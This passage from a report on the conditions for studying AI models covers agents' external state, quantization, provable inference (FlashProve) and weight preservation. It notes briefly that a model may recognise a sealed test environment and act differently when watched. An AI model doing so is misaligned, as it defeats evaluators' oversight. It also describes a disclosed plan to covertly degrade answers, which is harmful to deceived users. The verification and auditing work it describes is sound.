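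Frontier models meet this condition for people who control the servers, but not for customers of an ordinary commercial service, because customers can't choose which requests the server processes alongside theirs. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built similar fixed-order programs for its V4 models and claims that they reduce speed very little.

### State that lies outside the network

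When a model writes an ordinary answer, its weights and the text so far determine the probabilities for the next token. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that transformers have no internal working memory and in effect use their input, which grows as they write, in its place. A researcher who has the weights and the text can therefore stop the model at any token and restart it from there.

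Agents are harder to study, because they also save notes, run other programs, read websites and exchange messages with other agents. Suppose a researcher has the exclusive-or network's first neuron, but a remote service computes the second. The researcher can record the service's replies and replace them with zeros, so the ablation still works. But if the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, the researcher can't tell from the replies whether the neuron measures a sum or detects that both inputs are on. The weights would settle the question, but only the service's owner can read them, and the owner could also change them between runs.

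The table shows what a researcher needs to repeat an agent's run when part of the computation lies outside the model.

| Where part of the computation is | What the researcher needs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input text | The text | Nothing |
| Notes in a file | A copy of the file from that moment | Nothing |
| A program on the agent's computer | A saved copy of the whole machine | Nothing |
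| A live website | Recorded replies or a simulation | The site's own software and data |
| Another company's agent | Recorded messages or a simulation | That agent's weights, activations and instructions |

Recorded replies are enough to replay an agent's run only while the agent repeats its original requests. If an intervention makes it send a website a new request, no recorded reply exists. This is one reason AISI needed a second program to simulate the outside world when it replayed the July 2026 incident. The replays could show what Mythos 5 did when the simulated maintainer replied, but not how the real maintainer would have replied.

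The text itself can also be lost. When an agent's software replaces earlier history with a summary, researchers can't rerun the steps that led to the summary unless someone kept the original. Assistants that store notes about users between conversations raise the same problem, since an answer may depend on a note the user has since deleted.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists rules that rival governments might agree on. One would require developers to report the software around a model as well as the model itself. Another would bar frontier developers from building models that reason in vectors instead of text. With white-box access, researchers could still record those vectors, but they would have to translate them into text, for example with a natural language autoencoder, and the translation could be wrong.

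Frontier models therefore meet this condition when they answer a question from text alone, but usually not when they work as agents on the live internet. Experimenters can meet the condition for agents by running them in a sealed environment and keeping complete records, but a model may recognise such an environment as a test.

### Whether the model studied is the one in use

A researcher could have all four powers over a model that differs from the one people use. One common reason is reduced precision, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Before scaling, the 4-bit format of Kimi K3 allows only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Converting a model to this format can enlarge the difference between two weights, as when 0.74 and 0.76 become 0.5 and 1, or erase it, as when 0.76 and 1.2 both become 1. These errors may largely cancel out across a layer, but Cankaya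 found that the number format affected a model's outputs more than the type of GPU or the number of requests.

K3 doesn't have this problem, because Moonshot released the 4-bit weights it intends people to run. But a researcher who lowers the precision of another model's weights to fit it on the available processors is studying a slightly different network. The researcher needs to check any neuron or circuit that matters to the conclusion at the precision in use.

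A company can also change a model's behaviour while serving it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable disclosed that if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models, the company would make the model's answers worse without telling the user. The listed methods were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors and light fine-tuning. After public protest, Anthropic switched to sending such requests to an older model and telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed its original plan, but Forethought is concerned that a company could do the same thing secretly, perhaps to only a few users, and that outsiders who had studied the standard model would have no way to know.

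Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype for checking which model wrote an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach to each answer a proof that a model with those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where all three are tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list r of 1,000 numbers and test whether

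A(Br) = Cr

which takes only three million. A wrong C will almost always fail the test. FlashProve uses a more elaborate kind of proof, called a zkSNARK, that doesn't require the checker to see the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one GPU produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about 9 seconds. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

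Proving an answer still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as writing it, so a provider is unlikely to prove every answer. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9% to its GPU time. Suppose the provider secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers. If outsiders demanded proofs of 300 randomly chosen answers, they would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every substitution. The check works only if the provider can't predict which answers outsiders will choose.

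Such a proof would expose steering or fine-tuning, because the committed weights alone would not have produced the answer. It would expose a changed prompt only if the user could check the full prompt the proof covers. Evaluators would also need to confirm that the model they tested has the same fingerprint. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes using such proofs to let an auditor check whether a company has modified a model since its evaluation.

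FlashProve itself could also contain mistakes. The team used the proof checker Lean to prove that its protocol is secure, but Pogorelec notes that this doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Cankaya's exact repetition is an alternative that takes less compute. An inspector reruns a sample of answers and compares every bit, which takes about as much compute as running the model again but requires access to the weights.

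A developer's staff can meet this condition by studying the same file the company serves, at the same precision and with the same additions. Outsiders who use closed models can't yet confirm that they are studying the system the public uses. Anthropic itself describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

### Whether anyone keeps the weights

If a developer deletes the only copy of a model, researchers permanently lose all four powers over it. They may still have transcripts, but they can't test a new explanation of the model's behaviour. This matters because methods continue to improve after developers retire a model. Natural language autoencoders, for example, didn't exist when Claude 3 Sonnet was in use.

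Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, safety concerns, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a blog post, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

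Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model available. At the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier, storing weights the size of Kimi K3's costs about $31 a month. Running the model on one eight-GPU server, at $3 per GPU-hour, costs about $17,000 a month. This explains why Anthropic keeps its old models but retires them from public use. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models and says it hopes to make them public again at some point.

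The commitment doesn't mention checkpoints from training, which researchers need to study how an ability developed, and it doesn't clearly cover models that the company abandons before significant use. It also doesn't mention the software that ran the model. Cankaya found that major updates to GPU software changed a model's internal activity by 1 to 5%, so researchers who want to repeat an old run exactly will need the old software and either the old type of GPU or a program that imitates it.

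Frontier developers therefore only partly meet this condition. Anthropic's released models should survive as long as the company does, but outsiders can't inspect them without its permission. Open-weight models are more likely to remain available, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it whatever happens to the developer.
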